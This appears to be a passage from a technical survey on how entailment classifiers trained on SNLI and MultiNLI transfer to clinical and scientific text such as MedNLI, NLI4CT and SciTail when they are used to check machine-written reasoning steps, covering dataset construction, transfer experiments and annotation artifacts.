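# Domain shift in entailment classifiers used to check machine-generated scientific, legal and clinical reasoning

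## Entailment classifiers, their training data, and their use as step checkers

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how a statement, called the hypothesis, relates to a text assumed to be true, called the premise. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may be fully grown and there may be no stick.

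An entailment classifier is a model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each label. Most learned the task from SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of short, everyday sentences. People now also use them to check the step-by-step reasoning that language models write about experiments, contracts and patients. Any model that accepts or rejects single steps of such reasoning is a step verifier. Entailment classifiers are attractive as step verifiers because they are small and need little compute, and because checking whether a step follows from what came before seems similar to the task they learned. How closely the two tasks match depends on domain shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on.

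### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, with 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions. About 2,500 paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. They could use the caption and their knowledge of the world. The type of caption requested became the pair's label, so the three labels are almost equally common. The dog example above comes from the workers' instructions.

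For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each chose a label without knowing the writer's. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these cases, and all five matched in 58%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was lowest for neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

The captions also let workers assume that both sentences in a pair described the same event, because every pair was based on a photograph. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only under that assumption, which is often unjustified in specialist writing. Two trials of one drug can report different results without either being wrong, but a classifier trained on pairs that describe the same event may well label those results a contradiction.

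MultiNLI was an attempt to move beyond captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents, telephone calls and the 9/11 Commission's report. For each premise, the 387 annotators again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, producing 433,000 pairs. The training portion covers only five of the genres, and Williams and colleagues kept the other five for testing.

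Williams and colleagues limited the corpus's breadth by avoiding sources too difficult for untrained annotators. They also removed mathematical formulae, bibliographic references and lists by hand. The texts closest to scholarship in the corpus are five Oxford University Press books on the textile industry and child development.

The original MultiNLI tests had already shown that accuracy can fall sharply on a different kind of text. ESIM, one of the best neural networks of its day, scored 86.7% on SNLI's photo captions when trained on SNLI, but 60.7% when trained on MultiNLI, a drop of 26 points. Within MultiNLI, its accuracy barely changed between the five genres it was trained on (72.3%) and five it had not seen (72.1%). A small loss between genres of general English is therefore poor evidence that the loss will be small elsewhere. Classifiers have improved a great deal since. *Atomic-SNLI*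 (2026) reports 92.4% on SNLI sentence pairs for a classifier built on DeBERTa, an openly available language encoder from Microsoft, but that figure measures accuracy only on the kind of text the classifier was trained on.

### From three probabilities to a verdict on a step

A classifier of this kind joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a separator between them. The layers of the network combine information from both texts, and a last layer produces three raw scores, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

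$$p_E = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

and likewise for the other two labels. Raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Training adjusts the network over hundreds of thousands of pairs so that the human label receives more of the probability. At no point does the network have to derive the hypothesis from the premise. It only has to predict which label people gave.

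To check reasoning with an entailment classifier, a developer splits the text into steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and runs the classifier at least once per step, with earlier material as the premise and the new step as the hypothesis. The verifier accepts step $s_i$ if $p_E$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. The premise depends on the kind of step. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) separates steps that bring in a fact from steps that draw a conclusion. A factual step needs checking against an outside source. A conclusion is correct if a reader can infer it from the steps before it, even when one of those steps is false.

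Jaulmes and Alam (2026) built on this procedure in *LCoT-GV*, running a DeBERTa classifier over 8,000 long chains of reasoning by language models. A quarter of the chains were answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain at words such as "So" and "Wait", used up to five preceding steps as the premise, and drew a link to the new step wherever entailment or contradiction scored above 0.7. A second network then used the resulting graph, together with a numerical summary of each step's wording, to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its predictions on GPQA were 78% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, but this is only weak evidence that the individual links were right. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the summaries of wording with facts about the graph's shape, accuracy on GPQA fell to between 48% and 57%, so most of the useful signal did not come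 from the structure that the entailment classifier had supplied.

### Precision, recall and F1

Direct tests of a step verifier usually report three numbers. Suppose the aim is to catch bad steps. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad steps that the verifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

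If the aim is to pick out good steps instead, the same formulas apply with "good" in place of "bad", but the same verifier will generally get different numbers.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained DeBERTa on MultiNLI and two specialist collections, MedNLI (clinical notes) and SciTail (school science), and used the classifier while training a medical question-answering system. The classifier compares each claim the system writes with the passages the claim cites and keeps the highest entailment probability. At a threshold of 0.7, it caught unsupported claims with 87.5% precision and 84.2% recall, an F1 of about 86. These figures are probably somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 200 annotated pairs they used to measure performance.

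Classifiers without specialist training or other help can do much worse, even on non-specialist subject matter. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeBERTa classifier on 181 steps that a small language model had written while searching for answers to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators had found an evidence gap in 59% of the steps, meaning that the evidence gathered so far did not entail the claim. Given all of that evidence as its premise, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall on bad steps and recall on good ones) of 49.7%, where guessing scores 50%. The paper also reports a precision of 63.3% and a recall of 53.5% for the same classifier, which imply a balanced accuracy nearer 54%, still close to guessing.

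Their remedy was a hybrid in which a language model first picks out a quotation of 5 to 20 words and the classifier then checks the claim against that quotation alone. This brings the premise back to roughly the length of a caption. The hybrid reached 71.0% precision and 73.1% recall, for an F1 of 72.0. If 59% of steps are bad, that is slightly below the F1 of 74 that a verifier would get by flagging every step, with 59% precision and 100% recall. In six of the 13 missed gaps that Ji and colleagues examined, the classifier accepted evidence that was less specific than the question required, such as a year where it needed a date of birth.

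Some developers have kept the entailment labels but no longer use entailment classifiers to assign them. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use large language models to label each segment of a model's clinical or mathematical reasoning against sets of earlier segments. They write that existing NLI models are "not yet reliable enough" for long, specialised inferences from several premises, but they present this as a practical judgement and give no figure to support it.

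### A caption beside a trial result

The table shows a pair from SNLI, as printed by Bowman and colleagues, next to an invented example of a step a language model might write about a drug trial.

| | SNLI pair | Generated step |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Cardiovascular events occurred in 8.6% of patients on the drug and 10.0% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.01). |
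| Hypothesis | Some men are playing a sport. | The drug reduces cardiovascular events by 14%. |
| Knowledge needed | Soccer is a sport. | A hazard ratio of 0.86 means a rate 14% lower; an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. |
| Label | Entailment, from all five annotators | Entailment to many readers, neutral to a statistician |

The text being checked differs from the training text. The trial result contains terms that are unlikely to appear in a caption corpus. The number 14 is not in the premise, so a reader has to know what a hazard ratio is to derive it from 0.86. Changing a single number also matters far more than it does in captions. Chen and colleagues describe a system that recommends the right heart drug but credits it with a 38% reduction in events when the trial found 14%. The passages can also be much longer. The average premise has 14 tokens in SNLI and 22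 in MultiNLI, whereas the Wikipedia passages that Jacovi and colleagues used as evidence average 103 words.

**Different meaning of the label.** A strict reader could object that "males" in the soccer pair includes boys. None of the five annotators did, and they were right by SNLI's rules. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) call this "entailment by democracy" because the label records what typical readers take to follow. They accept this as a description of everyday language but object that it gives no standard for correct inference, since typical readers share well-documented fallacies. The reliance on typical readers was deliberate. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote the linguist Christopher Manning, who argued in 2006 that the judges should be careful, moderately informed people and not "semanticists or similar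 academics".

Specialists need a stricter standard. For clinical trials, *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) defines entailment as the hypothesis being true in every clinically plausible, protocol-compliant world where the premise is true. The 14% step fails that test because it is plausible that the drug does nothing and chance produced the difference. Other standards lie in between. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) covers generated decompositions, which break a hypothesis into simpler premises, and requires those premises to be "contextually sufficient" to prove the hypothesis.

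Even under the everyday standard, annotators disagree about the border between entailment and neutral, where a step verifier has to decide. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was neutral. All five agreed on only 105 pairs, and for 31 pairs the majority now chose entailment. Riedler and colleagues picked the pairs partly by how their labels had changed once annotators saw the photograph, so these figures are not error rates for SNLI as a whole. Still, annotators who split three to two rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on average, which looks more like firm disagreement than carelessness.

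The neutral label is part of the problem because it covers different kinds of cases. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that it includes unrelated sentences as well as hypotheses that merely add detail to the premise. An irrelevant remark in a chain of reasoning can therefore get the same label as a sound diagnosis with one unstated premise. Kohli and colleagues add a fourth label, "implied", for the weaker support that much clinical reasoning relies on.

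**Different base rate.** The base rate is the share of steps that are in fact valid. Write it as $\pi$, let $r$ be the share of valid steps that a verifier accepts and $f$ the share of invalid steps that it accepts. The precision of its acceptances is then

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid steps and 20% of invalid ones. If a third of the steps are valid, matching the share of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, then 69% of the steps it accepts are valid. With the same acceptance rates, that figure rises to 96% when 85% of the steps are valid and falls to 60% when 25% are.

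In real reasoning, the share of steps that are correct or supported varies widely. In the model-written answers that Jacovi and colleagues collected, 1,063 of 1,250 logical steps (85%) were correct. Of 3,502 pairings of a factual step with a retrieved passage, only 864 (25%) showed full support, though that number reflects failed searches as well as false claims. In *StepGap*, 41% of steps had no gap. A threshold that works well on one of these collections may work badly on another. Calibration is a separate issue: whether a score of 0.7 still means a 70% chance of being right, which expected calibration error helps to measure.

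The base rate also depends on who sets the standard. The results of Kohli and colleagues imply that physicians passed 160 of 305 segments of clinical reasoning, about 52%. Hedged and partly true segments counted as failures, so a more lenient rule would have raised the base rate for the same text.

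## Clinical notes and trial reports: MedNLI and NLI4CT

The shift from everyday sentences to specialist ones is well documented for entailment classifiers in medicine. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, built MedNLI by repeating the SNLI procedure with doctors instead of crowdworkers and hospital notes instead of photo captions. NLI4CT (2023) contains statements about clinical trial reports, with longer premises and more arithmetic. People wrote the original statements in both datasets, so the results concern medical text and provide little direct evidence about reasoning written by language models.

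### How clinicians wrote MedNLI

MedNLI's premises come from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records. Romanov and Shivade took sentences from the "Past Medical History" section of the notes, which the clinicians on their team considered the most informative. For each sentence, a clinician wrote one statement per label, as SNLI's workers had done. The clinician used only the sentence, medical knowledge and common sense. In the example from the instructions, "Patient has type II diabetes" entails that the patient has a chronic condition, contradicts the claim that the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication, and leaves open whether the patient has hypertension.

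Four clinicians produced MedNLI's 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises over six weeks. The training set has 11,232 pairs, the development set 1,395 and the test set 1,422. The sentences are short: premises average 20 tokens and hypotheses 6.

Before the main work, two radiologists each wrote hypotheses and then labelled the other's, for a total of 552 pairs. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two annotators, was 0.78. Each writer had produced the three labels in equal numbers, so chance agreement is one third, and the share of pairs on which they actually agreed follows from the definition of kappa:

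$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_o = 0.78 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.85$$

Most disagreements were about whether a statement was definitely true or only possibly true. One radiologist would consider what is usually true while the other considered exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. In the finished dataset each pair has only its writer's label, so nobody knows which labels a second clinician would dispute.

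The table shows two pairs that depend on medical knowledge. The one about blood tests appears in Romanov and Shivade, and the one about drug treatment appears in *Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (Nam, Yoon and Jung, 2019).

| | Blood tests | Drug treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | ALT, AST and lactate were elevated. | She received magnesium sulfate, labetalol, hydralazine, bed rest and betamethasone. |
| Hypothesis | The patient has abnormal LFTs. | The patient is pregnant. |
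| Knowledge needed | ALT and AST are liver enzymes, and LFTs are liver function tests. | Doctors use this combination for dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, with betamethasone to mature the baby's lungs before an early birth. |
| Label | Entailment | Entailment |

Every drug in the second pair has other uses, so the premise does not strictly guarantee a pregnancy, but pregnancy is the explanation a doctor would infer. MedNLI thus keeps SNLI's everyday standard of entailment but bases it on what a typical doctor, rather than a typical reader, would conclude.

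### The 2018 transfer experiment

Romanov and Shivade tested three neural networks, averaging six runs of each. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, adds up each sentence's word vectors and ignores word order. InferSent processes each sentence's words in order, turns the sentence into a single vector and compares the two sentence vectors. ESIM, the network from the original MultiNLI tests, also compares the two sentences word by word.

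The MedNLI paper compares in-domain training with direct transfer, where a classifier is used on a new domain without any training on it, and sequential transfer, where the network is trained on a large general corpus and then on the smaller medical one. The table gives accuracy on the MedNLI test set, calculated from the paper's reported baselines, gains and losses. Slate, the most useful MultiNLI genre here, consists of articles from the online magazine of that name.

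| Training data | Bag of words | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 70.2% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| SNLI only | 48.4% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| SNLI, then MedNLI | 72.0% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| Slate, then MedNLI | 72.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

When transferred directly from SNLI, InferSent lost 24.2 points and scored 49.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Training on a single MultiNLI genre gave similar accuracy, between 44.4% and 51.7% across five genres and three networks. InferSent's loss is close to ESIM's 26-point drop between SNLI and MultiNLI, so a loss this large is not peculiar to medicine.

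Sequential transfer was only slightly better than training on MedNLI alone. It added up to 1.9 points for the bag-of-words model, at most 0.9 for InferSent and nothing for ESIM. Starting with SNLI made InferSent and ESIM worse, even though SNLI is about seven times as large as any single MultiNLI genre, so the general corpus's content mattered more than its size. A variant with separate final layers for general and medical text raised the bag-of-words model's gain to 2.4 points but did little for the other two.

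Changing the word vectors helped more. These are lists of numbers that represent each word, learned from the words that appear near it in unlabelled text. InferSent gained 3.1 points when Romanov and Shivade replaced its general vectors with ones trained on Wikipedia and then on the MIMIC-III notes. Training vectors only on the notes added 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for biomedical abstracts, even though the notes contained about 0.8 billion tokens and the abstracts 2.3 billion. Both are medical text, but the notes have their own abbreviations and clipped grammar.

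Supplying medical knowledge directly was less successful. Moving the vectors of related terms in a medical dictionary closer together lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Using distances between terms in the dictionary to guide which words the network compared raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

The networks' errors fell into a few recurring types:

- **Lab values.** "WBC 12" entails that the white blood cell count is slightly elevated, but the predicted label was contradiction. A network has to know the normal range before it can compare anything with it.
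- **Abbreviations.** "No CP or fevers" entails that the patient has no angina, because CP stands for chest pain. The predicted label was neutral.
- **Medical and general knowledge.** One premise described a newborn who cried spontaneously, and the networks accepted the hypothesis that the infant was stillborn.

Confusion between entailment and neutral accounted for most errors, and this was also where the two radiologists had disagreed most.

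### What transformers changed

Transformers soon replaced these networks. Google released BERT in 2018 after training it to predict missing words in Wikipedia and books, and developers fine-tune it on labelled examples. BioBERT is BERT with further word-prediction training on biomedical papers. Competitors used both models in MEDIQA 2019, which used MedNLI for its inference track.

Nam and colleagues compared several training orders on the MedNLI test set:

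| Training sequence | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI only | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| MultiNLI, MedNLI | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| SNLI, MedNLI | 78.2% | 81.3% |
| MultiNLI, SNLI, MedNLI | 78.1% | 80.3% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, MedNLI | 78.0% | 82.6% |

General NLI data now helped in every order, by up to 3.6 points for BioBERT and 1.1 for BERT. The ranking of the orders is less certain, because an accuracy of about 80% on 1,422 pairs has a standard error of roughly one point, and Nam and colleagues kept the best result from several runs of each model.

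Cengiz, Sert and Yuret (2019), in *KU ai at MEDIQA 2019*, reached a different conclusion about the longer sequence. Their BioBERT scored 83.4% on the development set when trained on MedNLI alone, 85.8% when trained on SNLI first and 85.6% when trained on MultiNLI first. Training on both general corpora before MedNLI, in either order, gave only 84.9%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team stopped training when development accuracy peaked and chose the best of three runs. Together, the two experiments support one round of general NLI training before MedNLI, but whether a second round helps is unclear.

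Cengiz and colleagues also sorted the remaining errors by hand. When the classifier was trained on MultiNLI first, it missed 30 contradictions instead of 55, but errors that depended on numbers only fell from 30 to 29. Confusion between entailment and neutral still made up about 60% of all errors. General NLI data seems to have taught the classifier to recognise conflict between sentences, but it was unlikely to teach clinical facts such as the normal range of a blood test.

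MIMIC-III replaces names, dates and places with bracketed placeholders full of asterisks, which BERT splits into many meaningless tokens. Deleting the placeholders also raised accuracy in seven of eight configurations, by up to 2.2 points, so part of the medical domain's apparent difficulty came from formatting rather than inference.

The much higher scores in the competition's final ranking may overstate progress, because at least one relied on a feature of the dataset. The winner scored 98.0%, and Nam and colleagues came fifth with 90.6%. Every premise comes with exactly three hypotheses, one for each label, so Nam and colleagues grouped the hypotheses and made their system use each label once. If two of the three looked like entailment, one had to take another label. Cengiz and colleagues classified each pair separately, combined two BioBERT models and scored 84.7% on the same competition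 test. A step verifier could not use the grouping, because the steps in a chain of reasoning do not come in sets of one valid, one uncertain and one false step.

More recent tests give general language models instructions but no MedNLI training examples. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports English accuracies of 88.4% for GPT-5-mini, 86.3% for GPT-5, 76.8% for the smaller GPT-5-nano and 87.5% for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. On the Wolof version of the test, GPT-5-mini scored 33.0%, no better than guessing. *HealMed* (2026) reports English accuracies of 85.3% for GPT-5.4 and 88.7% for Google's Gemma-3-27B, but its sample is smaller, so the three-point gap means little.

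Without in-domain training, large language models do at least as well as the fine-tuned BioBERT classifiers of 2019, but they are far larger and cost more to run. Their scores are close to the 85% agreement between the two radiologists in the pilot. Above that level, a higher score may come more from better guesses about what a particular writer meant than from better medical judgement.

### Medicine or the annotators' habits

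In-domain fine-tuning, further training on labelled examples from the domain where the classifier will be used, clearly raises scores on MedNLI, but what the classifier learns from it is less clear. Romanov and Shivade trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached an F1 of 61.9. Comparable figures are 67.0 for SNLI and 53.9 for MultiNLI. This F1 is averaged over all pairs, so it equals accuracy when each pair has one label.

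A classifier that never saw the premise scored higher than InferSent did when it was trained on SNLI and tested directly on MedNLI, where it saw both sentences and scored 49.3%. Missing medical knowledge therefore cannot explain all of the 24-point loss in the transfer experiment. Training on MedNLI could teach InferSent medicine, but also how four clinicians tend to write true, uncertain and false statements.

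*MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) investigated those tendencies. Its own hypothesis-only classifier scored 62.6% on the test set and did best on contradictions, finding 73% of them. Herlihy and Rudinger then looked for words that occurred unusually often with one label, and for medical concepts that linked each hypothesis to its premise, and found three main habits.

To write a true statement for MedNLI, clinicians often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. For an uncertain statement, they often added a plausible cause or a common condition, such as smoking or obesity. For a false one, they often said that the patient was fine. Phrases such as "normal creatinine", "normal vision" and "no treatment" were therefore signs of contradiction, since few intensive-care patients have an unremarkable history. Of the pairs that fit this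 last pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. The other two patterns were weaker signs of the label. Of the pairs with an added cause or condition, 57.8% were neutral, and of those with a more general term, 45.2% were entailments. The base rate for each label was one third.

Herlihy and Rudinger also used AFLite to separate easy pairs from difficult ones. AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the pairs they usually label correctly, and repeats this on the rest. On the difficult test pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier's score fell from 63% to 40%, close to the 37% it would get by always choosing the most common label. Some of that drop is expected because AFLite keeps the pairs that simple classifiers tend to get wrong. The study also tested only a basic word-averaging classifier, so it does not measure how much a fine-tuned BioBERT depends on the same cues.

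Some evidence suggests that classifiers also learn real medical language. The vectors trained on hospital notes improved accuracy although the notes contain no entailment labels. In a comparison by Nam and colleagues, BioBERT beat BERT by 1.5 points after the same MedNLI training. The 85% to 88% that language models reach without MedNLI training also suggests that a reader with enough medical knowledge can recover most of the labels. Fine-tuning probably teaches both medicine and patterns specific to the dataset, and a MedNLI score does not separate the two.

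A classifier that has learned from MedNLI to associate "normal" with contradiction may reject a language model's correct statement that a patient's creatinine is normal, even when the premise gives a normal result. The same risk applies to classifiers trained partly on MedNLI and used to score generated medical answers, like the one in *MedAgent-R1*.

Pairing each reasoning step with an unrelated patient's notes would be a simple way to test whether a classifier uses the notes at all. If its verdicts barely change, its scores depend mostly on the wording of the steps.

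### NLI4CT and the reading of trial reports

Each premise in MedNLI is a single sentence, but many medical claims depend on a table or a page of results. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) built *NLI4CT*, a dataset of such claims. They collected 1,000 breast cancer trial reports from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, and divided each into eligibility criteria, intervention, results and adverse events. Four domain experts, one of whom did most of the work, wrote 2,400 statements about these sections. Forty percent of the statements compare two trials.

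Premises in NLI4CT average 230 tokens, about ten times as many as in MultiNLI, and a typical one contains about 22 facts, of which 8 are relevant. A statement might require a classifier to add up several kinds of heart problem among the adverse events and compare the total with a number. Another might require knowing that a patient who spends most of the day in bed fails a trial's fitness requirement.

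The experts first wrote a true statement and then changed it into a false one of similar style and length, to avoid verbal cues like those in MedNLI. Three volunteers later relabelled 100 statements and matched the original labels 85% of the time on average.

NLI4CT has only two labels, entailment and contradiction. Dropping neutral removes the boundary that caused most errors on MedNLI, but it also changes what contradiction means. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino et al., 2025), a later study of the same data, describes a closed-world rule, under which missing evidence can count against a statement. Its example is the claim that a trial has two separate cohorts, checked against a section that mentions only one daily dose of a drug. The label is contradiction, but under the SNLI instructions it would probably be neutral. A classifier moved between MedNLI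 and NLI4CT would therefore face a change in the labels as well as the text.

None of the models in the original tests beat a program that always answers "entailment", which gets an F1 of 0.67 because half of the test statements are true. BioBERT and BioMegatron, another model trained on biomedical text, had the highest F1, 0.644, after fine-tuning on the 1,700 training statements. Accuracy is more informative here, and RoBERTa had the highest at 64.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

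When Jullien and colleagues replaced each full section with just the relevant facts, the best F1 rose only to 0.667, so finding the right passage was not the main difficulty. BioBERT did worse on statements involving numbers or comparisons (0.588) than on the rest (0.686). It also scored 0.96 on its training examples, which suggests that it had largely memorised them.

BERT was more accurate without the trial report (60.6%) than with it (55.0%). Jullien and colleagues argue that the dataset still contains few misleading cues, because the statement-only classifier's F1 of 0.626 is below the score for always answering "entailment". That argument is weak, because always answering "entailment" gets a high F1 without distinguishing true statements from false ones, and its accuracy is only 50%. An accuracy of 60.6% without the report suggests that the careful rewriting did not remove every cue,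 although choosing the best training stage on the test set will have inflated that figure somewhat.

### Tests with altered statements

An accuracy score cannot show whether a classifier responds to the meaning of a statement or to its wording. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) therefore produced 5,000 altered versions of the 500 test statements for the *SemEval-2024 Task 2* competition. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the changes, and people corrected them. The wording is partly machine-written, but the underlying claims still come from the human experts.

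One original statement says that a treatment protocol lasts 14 days. Changing this to "2 weeks" preserves the meaning, while "3 hours" reverses the label. Other versions rephrase the whole sentence or put an irrelevant medical definition in front of it. Two measures summarise the classifier's response. Let $y_i$ be an original statement, $x_i$ its altered version and $f$ the predicted label, coded as 0 or 1:

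$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-|f(y_i)-f(x_i)|\bigr)$$

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(y_i)-f(x_i)|$$

Consistency is the share of label-preserving alterations for which the classifier's verdict stays the same. Faithfulness is the share of label-reversing alterations for which the verdict changes, counting only cases where the classifier was right about the original. Neither score is enough on its own, because a classifier that always answers "entailment" has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness.

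The highest F1 on the original statements was 0.80, below the 0.856 of the previous year's winner. Average consistency across the 25 systems was 0.67, so changes that preserved the meaning altered the verdict about a third of the time. The most consistent system, at 0.81, still changed its verdict in almost one in five cases. Such inconsistency is a serious weakness in a step verifier, because language models can express the same step in many ways.

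Systems with similar F1 scores could differ greatly in faithfulness. The five based on DeBERTa averaged an F1 of 0.76 and a faithfulness of 0.76, while the two based on GPT-4 averaged 0.77 and 0.91. One system built on BART, an older language model, had an F1 of 0.66 but a faithfulness of 0.03, because it almost never changed its verdict when the statement's meaning was reversed.

The competition also gives some evidence on whether general training data helps. Systems that used data beyond NLI4CT scored on average 0.056 higher in F1 and 0.132 higher in faithfulness than the others. But the extra data ranged from MultiNLI and MedNLI to altered statements that teams had written themselves, and the systems also differed in size and design, so these averages don't isolate the effect of general NLI data. A closer comparison is between two DeBERTa systems, one trained only on NLI4CT and the other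 also on MultiNLI and four other general collections. Both had an F1 of 0.77, but the system with general data scored 0.67 in faithfulness, compared with 0.79 for the other. Two systems are too few to settle whether general NLI data helps, but it did not reliably make a classifier more sensitive to changes in medical meaning.

### Light fine-tuning and its transfer

*Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models* (Jullien, Freitas and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2025 study, examines whether small language models can learn from NLI4CT with few resources. The four models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. They generate an answer in words, usually after written reasoning, so they are not entailment classifiers.

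The training method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices that contain far fewer numbers than $W$. The study set $r$, which controls their width, to 8 and $\alpha$ to 16. For each of several prompt styles, the models learned from 500 worked examples that GPT-4o-mini had written about NLI4CT statements. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

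LoRA fine-tuning raised F1 on NLI4CT by an average of 8 to 12 points for the four prompt styles that ask for reasoning, but lowered it by about 2 points for a prompt that asks only for the label. The choice of prompt had at least as much effect as fine-tuning, accounting for 44% of the variation in F1 that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 36% for LoRA.

The researchers then tested the same models, with no further training, on 400 pairs from MedNLI and 400 from the TREC 2022 Clinical Trials Track, where the task is to decide whether an invented patient qualifies for a trial. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, before and after LoRA with a step-by-step reasoning prompt. Jullien and colleagues reported these scores in the 2025 version.

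| Model | NLI4CT | MedNLI | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5 → 70.1 | 42.7 → 62.4 | 53.6 → 62.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 → 63.1 | 49.8 → 65.2 | 61.6 → 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 56.2 → 64.7 | 52.1 → 52.6 | 55.9 → 56.3 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | 68.0 → 72.9 | 69.0 → 65.7 | 63.2 → 62.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no LoRA | 80.0 | 79.9 | 69.2 |

According to the abstract, fine-tuning helped "75% of the models" on the two other datasets, MedNLI and TREC. More exactly, F1 rose in 24 of 32 combinations of model, prompt and dataset (11 of 16 on MedNLI and 13 of 16 on TREC). Many of the gains are small. The median change was about 1.3 points on MedNLI and 1.6 on TREC, less than the standard error of a score on 400 items, which is more than 2 points. The text of the 2025 version gives the largest loss as 3 points, but its results include a 5.9-point fall on TREC, from 56.2 to 50.3.

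The weakest models gained most. With this prompt, Llama and Qwen improved by 20 and 15 points on MedNLI, which is too much to be explained by chance. Phi was the strongest small model from the start and got worse on both other datasets. Before fine-tuning, it scored 69.0 on MedNLI, higher than any model scored there after fine-tuning. LoRA plausibly taught the weaker models how to approach entailment questions in general, and helped Phi less because it could already do this.

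Better formatting explains some of the gains with other prompts. When asked to criticise and revise its own answer, DeepSeek gave a usable label for 68.5% of the MedNLI pairs before fine-tuning and 90.2% after. Of the reasoning types in NLI4CT, multi-step arithmetic improved least, by 4.7 points, which is consistent with the persistent trouble with numbers in the BioBERT experiments.

The study provides little evidence about step verification, even though its worked examples contain machine-written clinical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's examples qualified for training whenever their final label was correct, even if a step was faulty. The test scores also count only final labels.

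## Research papers: SciTail, SciNLI and its successors

MedNLI kept SNLI's three labels but applied them to medical text. Scientific datasets often change the labels too, and "scientific inference" now refers to different tasks. In SciTail, a classifier decides whether a web sentence supports a fact from school science. In SciNLI, it decides how two sentences from a research paper relate to each other, and the later datasets MSciNLI and MisMatched extend that task to more fields. People wrote the sentences in all four datasets, so the results concern scientific prose, not machine-generated reasoning. The SciHal 2025 task, in which systems check generated claims against paper abstracts, is closer to verifying reasoning steps.

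### SciTail and school science

*SciTail* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2018) builds its hypotheses from 3,234 multiple-choice science questions by rewriting each question and its correct answer as a statement. The premises are related sentences, up to 40 per question, found by searching a large collection of web text. Nobody wrote either the questions or the web text for an entailment dataset, so SciTail should not show the habits of SNLI's writers.

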